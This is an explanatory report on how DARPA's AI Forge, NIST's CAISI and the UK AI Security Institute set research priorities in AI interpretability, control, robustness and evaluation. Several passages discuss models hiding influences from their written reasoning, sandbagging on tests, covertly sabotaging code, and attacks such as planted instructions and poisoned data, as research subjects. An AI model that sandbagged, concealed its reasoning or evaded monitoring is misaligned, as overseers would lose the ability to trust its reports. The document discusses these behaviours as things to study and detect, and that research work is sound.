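Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a university team wants to test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. The team gives a model 200 multiple-choice problems, then gives it the same problems with a remark that a teacher favours a particular wrong answer. The model switches to the teacher's answer on 80 problems. Its written reasoning mentions the teacher on 20 of these and presents an ordinary-looking argument on the other 60. The team also reruns the original problems to check whether chance explains the switches, and the model moves to the same wrong answers only 4 times. On this measure, the written reasoning left out an important influence in about three-quarters of the switches.

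This is almost exactly what Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy, so the study fits NIST's account of explainable AI. Under the 2025 outline, it also counts as an evaluation, and as a test, because the procedure is specified and repeatable. It is not validation, because no one has specified the model's intended use. However, NIST's principles do not come with funding, and none of CAISI's team descriptions mentions this kind of study.

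The study could have fit under XAI, particularly if the team had added an experiment on whether users trusted the misleading explanations. AI Forge is a better match because one of its interpretability challenges is to generate explanations automatically, and DARPA warns there of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. But the challenge calls for systems that check explanations continuously and adapt them to different users. The team would probably have to turn its one-off experiment into a tool and show that it works on something closer to a military task than multiple-choice problems.

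For AISI, the same team would do better to write about chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI wants to know where this monitoring may fail. The 60 silent switches are relevant, but a reviewer would probably want to know whether a model can also do something harmful without revealing it in its reasoning. To test this, the team might replace the teacher's remark with an opportunity to sabotage code.

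If an attacker had planted the remark in a document the model was reading, the study could also count as adversarial robustness research. The basic experiment would hardly change, but the team would need to vary the attack and measure how well the model kept to its task. Funders' definitions therefore influence what researchers study as well as who gets funded, because applicants add whatever the definition requires.

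### Whether progress in interpretability can be measured

Suppose the developer retrains the model, and it now mentions the teacher in 64 of the 80 cases instead of 20. Its faithfulness score rises from 25% to 80%. People may be able to rely on the model's explanations much more than before, or the model may have learned to mention teachers while still leaving out every other influence. The score can rise without anyone understanding the model's internals any better.

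Interpretability is hard to measure because "understandable" has no natural unit and depends on who is trying to understand. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had standard measures of whether a system's decisions were correct but were still developing measures of whether its explanations were correct. NIST's page on measurement still lists interpretability as "under investigation", although parts of the page date from 2024. DARPA's 2026 guide to AI Forge calls for rigorous interpretability benchmarks but does not name one that researchers could use now.

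AISI's agenda suggests avoiding the problem by giving interpretability a narrower task with a clear result, such as finding the situations that make a model behave maliciously. AISI points out that researchers could do this without "full neural network decompilation", which means translating the whole network into something people can read. Researchers can then compare tools that look inside the model with tools that only observe its behaviour, a comparison AISI considers essential.

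For example, suppose a model sandbags on 100 tests. A person reading its written reasoning catches 90 of these cases, and a probe of its internal activity catches 85, including 8 of the 10 that the reader missed. Together they catch 98, so the probe is worth building, but a funder who compared only their separate scores would cancel it.

The objection to this approach is that a method may succeed at a narrow task with very little understanding. A probe can detect sandbagging without anyone knowing why it works, and it may stop working on the next model. Researchers also need test cases where they already know the right answer, which they usually create by deliberately training the bad behaviour into a model. Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arose on its own.

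DARPA's challenge on causes sets a more demanding standard because it calls for testable claims about which mechanisms produce a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Researchers could measure this by making predictions in advance. Suppose one group studies a model's internals and correctly predicts its behaviour in 90 of 100 unfamiliar situations, while another group that has seen only the model's past behaviour gets 72 right. The difference is a reasonable estimate of how much studying the internals improved the predictions. If the scores were 73 and 72, the internal account might still be true, but it would have barely improved the predictions.

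A prediction test of this kind seems the most promising basis for comparing projects, because researchers with very different ideas of "understanding" could all take part. Success on a small model would not show that a method also works on a large one. DARPA says that interpretability methods do not currently scale and still depend on experts analysing each case. A funder would therefore have to repeat the comparison on frontier models, and would usually need the developer's permission to look inside them.

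## How did a sentence in a US policy plan become a research programme?

AI Forge began as one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. The sentence recommended that DARPA launch a programme with CAISI and NSF to advance AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It contained no budget, start date or list of problems. Over the next ten months, officials and AI companies turned it into 15 research challenges, and universities then competed to work on them.

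### Interpretability and evaluation in the plan

AGORA's archive copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the administration's reasons for funding this work. Developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in "defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake".

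"Other applications" could include hospitals or air traffic control, but in the next sentence the plan promised benefits only for national security, and it put a defence agency in charge. If the administration had given the job to a health agency, the resulting challenges would probably have been about patients. The same passage recommended making these three subjects a priority in the next federal plan for AI research, and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

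Evaluation has its own heading in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, and the administration gave a different reason for it. Evaluations can measure how reliable AI is in regulated industries, and regulators might eventually use them when they apply existing law. The plan divided this work among several bodies:

- NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems.
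- NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies would support the science of measuring AI.
- CAISI would host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.
- The Department of Energy and NSF would pay for places to try out AI in realistic settings, such as farming, transport and healthcare.
- The Department of Commerce would convene NIST's AI Consortium to work on new measurement science.

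Interpretability therefore got a named programme with one lead agency, while measurement science got a general promise of support from several. Checking whether one agency has launched one programme is easier than checking whether four or more have "supported" a science. The two subjects are also hard to separate, because testing whether an interpretability method works requires measurement. DARPA eventually included evaluation problems in AI Forge as well.

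### From the plan to 15 challenges

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to agree on the research problems. Eight frontier AI companies took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen agencies from the intelligence community and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), and other government representatives. DARPA also drew on the plan and on "conversations with its authors", which were a sensible way to interpret a very short instruction. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* names the official authors as Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, in his national security role.

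In June 2026 DARPA published five challenges in each of the three areas. One interpretability challenge concerns AI agents, which set goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories. An investigator needs to know why an agent took a series of actions, not just why a model produced one word. DARPA suggests that researchers look for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, or trace odd behaviour to a particular part of the model's training. DARPA says the control area aims for AI systems that reliably do what people intend.

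The robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers who learn from repeated attempts, groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over some members, systems that keep learning while in use, and better ways to measure robustness. Measurement is difficult because a high score on a fixed test could be very misleading. If a defence blocks 98% of the attacks in the test, an attacker with one attempt has a 2% chance of success. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. DARPA warns that an AI attacker could make thousands of attempts a second.

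Each area also has one challenge about evaluation. Researchers would look for ways to check the work of AI systems that do science, predict from tests how an agent will perform in real use, and benchmark robustness. A fifth of the list is therefore measurement research, although the plan covered evaluation under another heading.

### What DARPA asked the universities

DARPA published a request for information along with the challenges on 1 June and gave US universities three weeks to reply. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) allowed one response per university, authorised by its vice president for research or an equivalent official. DARPA would not review responses from individual researchers. It asked each university to rank the three areas by interest but did not ask what other problems the programme should cover.

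Many of the questions were about readiness for defence work. DARPA asked whether a university could host classified research, what partnerships it had with defence contractors, and whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. Universities that could not accept shared intellectual property were told not to respond. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, a coordination team there reviewed researchers' submissions and did not guarantee that any would be included in the university's response.

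DARPA received nearly 130 responses and says they validate an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The responses are weaker evidence than that, because each was at most eight pages long and brought a university closer to projects that DARPA expected to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. They show that universities wanted to take part, but not that their researchers would have chosen the same 15 problems.

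### How the programme chooses projects

*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform, describes the selection process. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that manages the competition, sends a call for proposals to universities in the AI Forge forum. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge. A Governing Council selects some of the abstracts, the teams behind them present their projects at a Pitch Day, and the council picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a contract with each winning university. Each winning team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrates its results to the council.

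In the first cycle, a project's budget could not exceed $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing and access to AI models they need on top of that, and there is no fixed limit per project. They are also expected to release what they make under a permissive open-source licence. A university outside the programme, or a company that contributed nothing, could then use it too, which fits the public-good argument for government funding.

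The one-abstract rule keeps reviewing manageable. Even if all 129 institutions on GovSignals' list applied, the council would have 645 pages of abstracts to read. But a university with a dozen strong research groups gets the same single entry as a university with one, so it has to choose among its groups before the council sees anything. Researchers can partly get round this by joining teams led by other universities, which doesn't count against their own university's limit.

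Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, though a researcher on an H-1B work visa can be its technical lead. National laboratories cannot take part, which excludes some people with experience of classified testing.

The council's decisions may matter more than the list of challenges, because the awards will show which challenges the government puts first. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If the council chose six projects from the June list, at least nine of the 15 challenges would get no project. GovSignals describes the council's role without naming its members.

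The first cycle has closed, according to the programme's site, which GovSignals runs. The site showed no active projects in August 2026 and still listed no winners in late November, 16 months after the Action Plan. So far, the public can judge AI Forge only by the problems it has published.

### A shorter list and a fourth area

DARPA said it would update the challenges every six months because AI research changes quickly. The list for the second cycle, on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth area, AI assurance.

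| Area | Challenges in June 2026 | Challenges in the second cycle | Main question in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 | Can people detect failures early, find the causes and correct them? |
| Control | 5 | 3 | Can people keep authority over AI agents as goals change and AI becomes more capable? |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 | Can a system keep working as attackers adapt, and recover after an attack? |
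| Assurance | None | 2 | Can people verify difficult AI results and justify continued trust in a system? |

One assurance challenge is to verify the scientific results of AI systems that exceed human expertise. The other is to maintain a defensible case for using a system on a particular mission as conditions change. Suppose a system for reading satellite images finds 95% of vehicles in tests, and the army approves it. Six months later, the developer has updated the model and the army is using the system in a snowier region. The original score may no longer justify the approval, and someone has to decide what new evidence would justify it.

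Neither subject is entirely new. In June, checking AI-generated science was classed as an interpretability challenge, and predicting an agent's performance on a mission as a control challenge. The fourth area seems to be mostly a new category for evaluation work that never fitted the original three very well. But it also makes evaluation more visible and extends the problem from approving a system once to checking that the approval still holds.

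Poisoned training data, systems that keep learning, and robustness benchmarks no longer have their own challenges. They might still fit under the broader headings, but applicants now have to argue that they do. This affects universities that lose in one cycle, because they can submit a revised idea in a later cycle only if it matches the challenges published for that cycle.

Frequent revision lets AI Forge replace a problem within months if companies have already solved it, whereas IARPA's BENGAL programme chose its problems more than two years before the main work began. But a 12-month AI Forge project will usually run through two revisions, so a team could finish its work after DARPA has dropped the problem.

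### Who was in the room

Taxpayers fund AI Forge, but neither DARPA's nor NSF's account of who attended the January workshop mentions university scientists, consumer groups or civil liberties organisations. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. It also names the participating universities, but not the companies. Critics could reasonably object that the industry under study and the agencies that want to use its products together wrote a public research agenda.

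DARPA tells the companies that the programme will increase their "national security credibility" and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A company could therefore influence the methods that officials will later use to check its models. Once company representatives join the forum, they may also read the universities' responses to the June request.

The challenge on systems that keep learning shows most clearly how the participants' needs affected the list. DARPA writes that it "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Commanders may well need a system that adapts faster than engineers can retrain it. But an attacker can feed such a system bad data while it learns, and research could help settle whether the benefits outweigh that risk. The challenge is to make these systems secure, so a team that doubted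 they should be used at all would be proposing an answer the funder hadn't asked for.

The 15 challenges also leave out some problems, such as whether rejected loan applicants get accurate explanations and how chatbots affect the children who use them. Other agencies could fund that work, and a national security programme can't cover everything. But AI Forge is the only new programme assigned to an agency in the Action Plan's passage on interpretability, so its choice of subjects affects which interpretability research gets funded in the US.

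The programme's stated hypothesis is also about adoption. NSF and DARPA expect industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster as a result of "pre-competitive" research, which rival companies can share because it comes before any product. Good interpretability research will sometimes show that a system isn't fit to use. That finding would help the officer who avoids relying on the system, but it would count against a programme judged by adoption.

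The reply to the objection is that these participants know things outsiders don't. A chief AI officer at an intelligence agency knows which unanswered questions have kept a system out of use. The companies know how their models fail. University researchers need frontier models and computing power that they could not afford on their own. NSF's Erwin Gianchandani describes the programme as a way to link the companies' advances, the universities' research and talent, and "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community".

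This is a good argument for inviting companies and defence agencies, but a weaker one for leaving out the scientists who would do the work, since they know which problems are ready for research and which are still too vague. A company could also supply a model without having a say in the research agenda, though it might refuse.

The public had an earlier chance to comment, when the White House's science office asked for views on the Action Plan in February 2025. Just Security lists AI companies, think tanks and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, among those that replied. University and start-up researchers, including Bau and McGrath, also replied in *AI Action Plan RFI*. In June 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) urged federal agencies to fund ambitious work on robustness and interpretability for national security. Support for interpretability research therefore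 went well beyond the companies, and a list written by academics would probably have included it too. But the consultation took place before the 15 challenges existed, so none of these groups could comment on them.

The objection is stronger against the process than against the results. There is no evidence that a company kept a problem off the list, and several challenges could produce findings unwelcome to companies. But outsiders can't rule this out without the companies' names or a record of the problems that participants proposed and rejected. DARPA could publish both without revealing secrets.

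### What 12-month awards favour

Twelve months is short for research that DARPA calls foundational. A team that spends three months hiring a researcher and two preparing its demonstration has seven left for the work, while a group that already has the staff, the software and a promising early result can use most of the year. The awards therefore favour established groups extending methods that already partly work, at universities whose lawyers can handle a government contract quickly.

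They also favour results that a team can demonstrate. A tool that flags a failing agent makes a better demonstration than a careful finding that a popular method doesn't work, although the finding might save other researchers years. One interpretability challenge is to develop a broadly applicable science of what causes a model's behaviour. In a year, a team might show that one method predicts the failures of one family of models, but it could not test whether the method still works on models released two years later.

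Short awards can make sense. Suppose DARPA has $7.5 million and can fund either one five-year project or five one-year projects at $1.5 million each. If each short project has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so the five-year project is the better bet only if its own chance is higher. But if a problem takes at least three years to solve, each one-year project has almost no chance of success, and funding five of them doesn't help.

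The US government funds longer research elsewhere. NSF renewed an institute for AI and physics for another five years (MIT News, *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*, 2026). The Department of War gave a Texas university $9.9 million over five years for AI in manufacturing, communications and cybersecurity (Prairie View A&M University, *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense*, 2026). That is about $2 million a year, not far above AI Forge's first-cycle cap, so the main difference is how long the money lasts. NSF has also started X-Labs, an initiative for large scientific bets, with $1.5 billion, enough to fund a thousand AI Forge projects at the cap. Ruiz discusses X-Labs with the officials in charge in *A New Model for Science Funding* (2026).

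The two five-year awards are for other subjects, so they don't help a researcher with a five-year plan for interpretability. That researcher could apply repeatedly to AI Forge, which should issue new calls about every six months, but each application would have to fit the current challenges. A team that won its first award and had an even chance of winning each of the next two would have a one-in-four chance of completing a three-year plan. Many researchers would probably propose a one-year project instead.

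## How does a national measurement institute choose among measurement problems?

DARPA built AI Forge around the needs of defence and intelligence agencies. NIST, as a national measurement institute, serves a much wider group. It calibrates thermometers for laboratories and large force gauges for aerospace manufacturers, and sells reference materials that food companies use to check the nutritional content of their products. Each year it performs 14,000 calibrations for 360 customers and sells 30,000 units of reference material to 2,900 customers (NIST, 2024). NIST can't meet all these customers' needs, let alone everyone else's. To choose among them, its staff collect needs from industry and ask whether a missing measurement is holding up progress and whether a public laboratory is the right one to supply it.

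### Deciding which measurements to supply

The Wright brothers designed a wing from published data, but it gave only a third of the lift they expected. They concluded that the data were wrong, built a balance to measure lift accurately, and used the new figures to design the aircraft that made their first powered flight in 1903. NIST's *An Assessment of the United States Measurement System* (2006) opens with this story as an example of a measurement barrier. More accurate data on, say, the weight of the wing fabric would have helped the brothers much less, because the obstacle was the lift data.

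When someone proposes a new reference material, NIST staff consider how many people might use it, whether a law or regulation calls for it, and whether a private company could produce it instead. The source is *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Considering whether a company could produce the material is a practical application of the public-good argument.

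The number of users can be a poor guide to a measurement's importance. NIST's million-pound deadweight machine calibrates very large force gauges for aerospace manufacturers and the US military. These customers are few, but NIST officials told GAO that a single calibration can support many millions of dollars of economic activity. Similarly, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would have few users but might still matter more than a popular benchmark for office work.

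NIST hears about needs mainly through its technical staff, who meet companies at conferences, trade shows and laboratory visits. It also looks at requests for one-off measurements outside its usual catalogue, such as measurements of a prototype. These requests are probably better evidence of demand than survey answers because making one takes a company some effort, but they come only from firms that already know what NIST can do. Participants in all five of GAO's focus groups said NIST's capacity for outreach was limited.

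### The 2007 assessment

In the mid-2000s NIST tried to collect measurement needs from much of the economy at once. According to NIST, its acting director, Hratch Semerjian, told a House subcommittee that the goal was to ensure that the nation's "highest-priority measurement needs are identified and met".

Between October 2005 and June 2006, NIST staff held 15 workshops, interviewed company representatives and read 164 technology roadmaps, in which industries set out the research they expect to need. They asked more than 1,000 contributors which measurement problems in their field were barriers to innovation.

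NIST released the results in February 2007. It had documented 723 unmet needs, 386 from roadmaps and 337 from one-page case studies. Each case study recorded the innovation at stake, its economic significance, the measurement problem and possible solutions. NIST staff wrote 244 of the case studies, and outside experts or published sources then had to confirm the facts. NIST did not check needs from roadmaps and workshops in this way, because it considered the groups behind them knowledgeable enough to vouch for their own work.

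The most common barrier was inadequate accuracy. Many industries also lacked sensors that could monitor a process in real time, and several lacked standards and benchmarks for the performance of whole systems. The lack of system-level standards and benchmarks is the barrier closest to AI. More than 70% of the case studies on software concerned measuring the performance and reliability of software and hardware. NIST said people had paid too little attention to measuring performance in practice because computing power had advanced so rapidly. Keller and colleagues now make much the same complaint about AI.

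The assessment set out to find the highest priorities and produced a good inventory of 723 needs, but it did not rank them. NIST warned that federal laboratories would struggle to prioritise as the inventory grew, and said that they would have to develop criteria together. The assessment did record who might solve each problem. More than 60% of the case studies gave public bodies a key role, which still left public laboratories with over 200 to choose among.

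When NIST released the assessment, it promised to use the results in its strategic planning (NIST, 2007). In July it appointed Clare Allocca to head a new office that would run the second phase (NIST, 2007). By 2018, NIST had not repeated the assessment, and its officials told GAO that it had been time-consuming and of limited use in identifying unmet needs.

GAO recommended comprehensive reviews because NIST's usual methods can miss measurement needs that fall between its laboratories. A large survey will mostly repeat what specialists already know about their own industries, but it may reveal problems that belong to no single laboratory. AI is a likely source of such problems, since testing a medical chatbot might need a statistician, a software engineer and a doctor.

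### CAISI's 21 questions

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the 2007 inventory is a much shorter list by Keller and colleagues at CAISI, with 21 numbered questions under ten topics.

| Part of the list | Topic | Questions | Example of what researchers need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Construct validity | 3 | How to define and measure "AI-driven productivity" |
| Validity | Generalisation | 3 | Whether results before release predict what happens afterwards |
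| Validity | Benchmark design | 3 | How far scores depend on wording, or on overlap with training data |
| Validity | New instruments | 2 | When one AI system can reliably grade another |
| Interpreting results | Uncertainty | 1 | How to identify, quantify and communicate it |
| Interpreting results | Baselines | 1 | What to compare an AI system with, including people assisted by AI |
| Interpreting results | Comparison | 2 | How to compare or combine different evaluations |
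| Interpreting results | Reporting | 2 | Which details evaluators and benchmark developers should publish |
| Measurement in the field | Outcomes | 3 | How AI changes results over time, and whether safeguards work |
| Measurement in the field | Consultation | 1 | How to involve users, experts and the public |

Eleven of the questions are about validity and only four are about measurement in the field. Keller and colleagues call the list "non-exhaustive" and don't present these counts as measures of importance.

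Not all 21 questions need new science. One that doesn't is how testing several models should differ from testing one. Suppose two models take the same 400 problems, and model A gets 328 right (82%) while model B gets 316 (79%). If an evaluator treats these as separate tests, the gap of 3 percentage points has a standard error of 2.8 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the models had the same result on 372 problems, only A solved another 20, and only B solved the remaining 8. Comparing them problem by problem then cuts the standard error to 1.3 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Statisticians have used such paired comparisons since the 1940s, so on this point the field mostly needs clear guidance that people follow, which costs less than research.

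### Construct validity and the meaning of productivity

Keller and colleagues use productivity as an example of something hard to define. Suppose a team of programmers completes 40 changes to a program in a month, spending 400 hours writing them and 40 hours reviewing them. With an AI assistant, the team completes 50 changes in the same writing time, but review takes 100 hours because nobody knows the code well. The team later removes five of the 50 changes because of faults, whereas it removed none of the original 40.

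Productivity rose by 25% when measured by the number of changes completed, and by 10% when measured by changes per hour of work. Output per hour fell by about 1% when only lasting changes were counted. An AI company could honestly advertise the 25% rise, and a sceptic could honestly report the fall. Measurement researchers can't decide for everyone which definition is right, but they can work out which one suits a given decision and persuade evaluators to choose it before seeing the results.

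Another measurement problem is how to distinguish an AI system's best or worst performance from its average reliability. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and each attempt is independent. In five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. An official worried about misuse needs the first figure, because an attacker may need only one success, while a hospital that needs the task done correctly five times a day needs the second.

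### Where uncertainty comes from

Metrologists often draw up an uncertainty budget, in which they list every source of uncertainty, estimate its size and combine the estimates. Keller and colleagues ask how AI evaluators should do the equivalent.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 400 problems. Random selection of the problems gives the score a standard error of 2 percentage points. The evaluators also find that rewording the instructions changes the score, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points.

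The evaluators can collect 1,600 answers from the model. If they use 1,600 different problems with one set of instructions, the combined uncertainty falls only to 3.2 points, because the wording of the instructions still contributes 3 points. If they keep the 400 problems and try each with four wordings, it falls to 2.5 points, and they don't have to write another 1,200 problems. An evaluator who reports only the usual error bar would probably make the worse choice.

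Repeating a test does not remove a consistent grading error. Suppose an AI grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time will score 34%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 83%. The true gap of 70 points shrinks to 49, however many problems the evaluators add. They can estimate the error by having people also grade a sample of the answers, but they must then show that the correction holds for new models and subjects.

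### Whether tests predict behaviour after release

Officials who rely on pre-release tests of a model probably need an answer to this question more than any other on the list. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no dangerous advice. If those conversations were a random sample of real use, the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous advice was below about 0.3%. With 10 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 30,000 dangerous ones a day. The sample is also not random, because testers have to guess how people will use an unreleased product.

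A test's predictions are hard to check later if developers change their models in response to the results. Suppose a test finds that one model gives dangerous advice in 5% of difficult cases and another in 1%. The first model's developer adds a filter before release, and both models then give dangerous advice in 1% of such cases. A researcher who compared the test results with later records might conclude that the test had no predictive value, although the developer added the filter because of it. The researcher would need to know what the developer changed and, ideally, to compare the model with and without the filter. Keller and colleagues list the effect of safeguards as a separate question, but one study might have to measure both that effect and the test's predictive value.

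The developer usually holds the records of real use, but outsiders may get to see more of them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but there are many doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure such access produces useful results. For this question, useful access would have to continue after release, when people have had time to use the model in unexpected ways.

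### The consortium's six task groups

NIST has also asked outsiders to help set priorities. Its AI Consortium, which it renamed and gave a broader purpose on 29 May 2026, grew out of a group of more than 280 organisations. NIST describes six task groups:

- The evaluation and measurement methods group identifies and prioritises gaps in evaluation science.
- The zero draft group works on a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.
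- The annotation group helps to build tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA on weaknesses of language models that matter to intelligence analysts.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares methods of measurement and evaluation.

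The methods group is the closest thing NIST has to a committee on research priorities for AI measurement. It covers "gaps, barriers and open questions" and takes input from different sectors and kinds of organisation. The announcement doesn't include criteria for ranking the gaps. The other five groups each have a product or a subject, so NIST had made several choices before the methods group could advise on them.

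NIST chose some of the consortium's focus areas for their practical application, based on "current domestic priorities", according to its page for applicants. The other focus areas cover measurement methods with broad uses. In 2006, NIST gave fuller reasons for picking the car, semiconductor and software industries. It said they were economically and socially important, depended heavily on innovation, and had known measurement problems. A critic could check those claims against evidence much more easily than a choice based on "current domestic priorities". NIST also says the consortium's activities may change as government priorities do. It published examples of the focus areas in an official notice, but gives the complete list of activities only to members.

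In its notice, NIST (2026) cites a 2020 law, a 2025 executive order and the AI Action Plan as the basis for the consortium's work. NIST's other recent work suggests its priorities. In August, it joined the national Genesis Mission through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

### Zero drafts and ARIA

Private organisations write most technical standards in the United States, and NIST staff usually take part as advisers. NIST officials told GAO that a new standard can take from 18 months to a decade, by which time an AI test may be useless. To speed this up, NIST staff collect views from interested people and write a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as thorough as possible. They then submit it to a private standards body, which can change it.

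A zero draft lets a committee start by debating a complete text, when it might otherwise spend a year agreeing on an outline and definitions. But the people who write the first version have a lot of influence over the last one. If the draft defines validation only as a check on whether a system suits its buyer, someone who wants it to cover harm to third parties has to persuade the committee to reopen the definition.

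In NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, evaluators test an AI application using standard tests of the model, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and field tests in which people use it more or less normally. The field tests make ARIA one of NIST's main attempts at field measurement, the subject of only four items on CAISI's list.

The consortium's annotation group supports ARIA. Annotators usually read records, such as conversations with a chatbot, and label what they find. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 conversations and each marks ten as harmful, but only five conversations are marked by both. They have given the same label to 90 conversations, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree on about 82. By Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that allows for chance, their agreement is 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before ARIA's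 evaluators can say how often an application causes harm, they need annotators who can agree on what counts as harm.

### Work published since the summer

NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that the consortium's activities would "resume in earnest" in August 2026. Its page for applicants, updated on 20 October, describes the consortium's aims but no results.

On 27 July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST had launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers have never seen the data, their models can't score well by memorising the answers, so the platform could address one of the questions about benchmark design. In August NIST consulted on its TEVV-Athlon framework.

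CAISI's draft on uplift followed on 24 November, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February. The draft is the later work most clearly linked to the list of questions, because Keller and colleagues had asked whether AI can improve people's ability to do physical tasks such as laboratory biology. To answer that question, someone still has to recruit people, give only some of them access to the AI system, and compare how the two groups do in a laboratory.

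### The British laboratory's narrower brief

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has a more specific commercial purpose for its AI work, since its Centre for AI Measurement is meant to help bring tools for checking AI systems to market. NPL can leave the testing of frontier models to the AI Security Institute, whereas NIST has both jobs.

NPL's brief makes some needs easier to find, because a firm that sells checks on AI systems can explain which measurement it lacks. NPL can later see whether the firm uses its method. But work on a problem that no customer will pay to check, such as the gradual effect of chatbots on how pupils learn to write, may be hard to justify in a programme like this. NPL's contract of about four years still gives it more time for questions that take longer to study than AI Forge's 12-month projects allow.

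### Who turns up

Collecting needs from stakeholders favours those organised enough to state them. In the 2007 assessment, a single semiconductor roadmap supplied 34 needs, while roadmaps that mentioned any needs averaged just under three. The semiconductor industry does depend on measurement, but it was also used to writing down its needs. NIST left agriculture and food, telecommunications and aerospace out of its sector analysis because it had collected too few case studies from them. It warned readers not to conclude that these sectors had no serious measurement problems.

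The consortium may have a similar bias. Only organisations can join, and they must contribute something, such as expertise, data or models. NIST selects suitable applicants on a "first-come, first-served" basis. Each member signs a research agreement that names everyone taking part. A large AI company has lawyers who can handle this easily, while a patients' group that has collected complaints about a diagnostic system might have useful evidence but nobody free to attend meetings.

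Members also agree to use only approved text in public statements about the consortium, and NIST asks them to submit opinion pieces for clearance. This probably stops companies from using membership as an advertisement. It could also make it harder for a member to say publicly that the methods group has chosen the wrong gaps.

NIST staff could write case studies on behalf of people who are affected by AI systems but have no seat in the consortium, rather than wait for them to come forward. They wrote most of the case studies for the 2007 assessment. Keller and colleagues write that researchers and developers typically conduct evaluations with little public involvement, but they treat this problem as one more open question.

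### From a list to an order of priority

A list of 21 questions helps researchers find a subject, but it doesn't show a laboratory manager which to work on first. A simple way to rank projects is to multiply the value of success by the chance of success and by the chance that nobody else would do the work, then subtract the cost.

Suppose guidance on reporting results would be worth $20 million and cost $1 million, with a 90% chance of success and a 50% chance that nobody else would write it. Its expected net value is $8 million. A reliable way to predict behaviour after release would be worth $200 million and cost $6 million, with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance that nobody else would develop it. Its expected net value is $12 million, so it should come first. If its chance of success is only 5%, its expected net value drops to $3 million and the guidance should come first.

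NIST has to rank its own projects whenever it assigns staff, and ranking 21 questions is a much smaller job than ranking 723 needs. The estimates behind a ranking would be rough, so publishing it could give guesses more authority than they deserve. Outside researchers may also do better to choose questions that suit their skills than to follow NIST's order. But publishing the estimates would let a company point out that it had already solved a problem, or a hospital explain why another was worth far more than officials thought.

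Until the methods group publishes a ranking, the best public evidence of CAISI's priorities is the order in which it issues guidance. CAISI started with automated benchmarks and has now moved on to uplift.

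## How does a security institute choose which risks to study and which outside work to fund?

NIST's staff usually start from a measurement that somebody lacks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) start from a harm, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power station, and work towards a test that would show how close AI systems are to causing it. AISI also funds outside researchers, including some who work on subjects its own teams do not study.

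### Three criteria applied to three risks

In its research agenda of May 2025, the AI Security Institute lists three factors that it considers when it chooses research areas:

- whether the risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly bad;
- whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solution.

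AISI doesn't weight the factors or explain whether a risk has to meet all three. The criterion is severe and widespread harm "or" a threat to national security, but AISI writes "and" when it introduces its list of risk areas. Under the "and" wording, a harm to millions of people that didn't threaten national security would not qualify.

AI-assisted cyberattack meets the test under either wording, since an attack could shut down hospitals or the power supply. The most advanced AI also matters here. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that, in one narrow set of cyber tests, the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. AISI can also work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security. The government has less of an advantage with some solutions, because software companies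 have to write most of the fixes for their own products.

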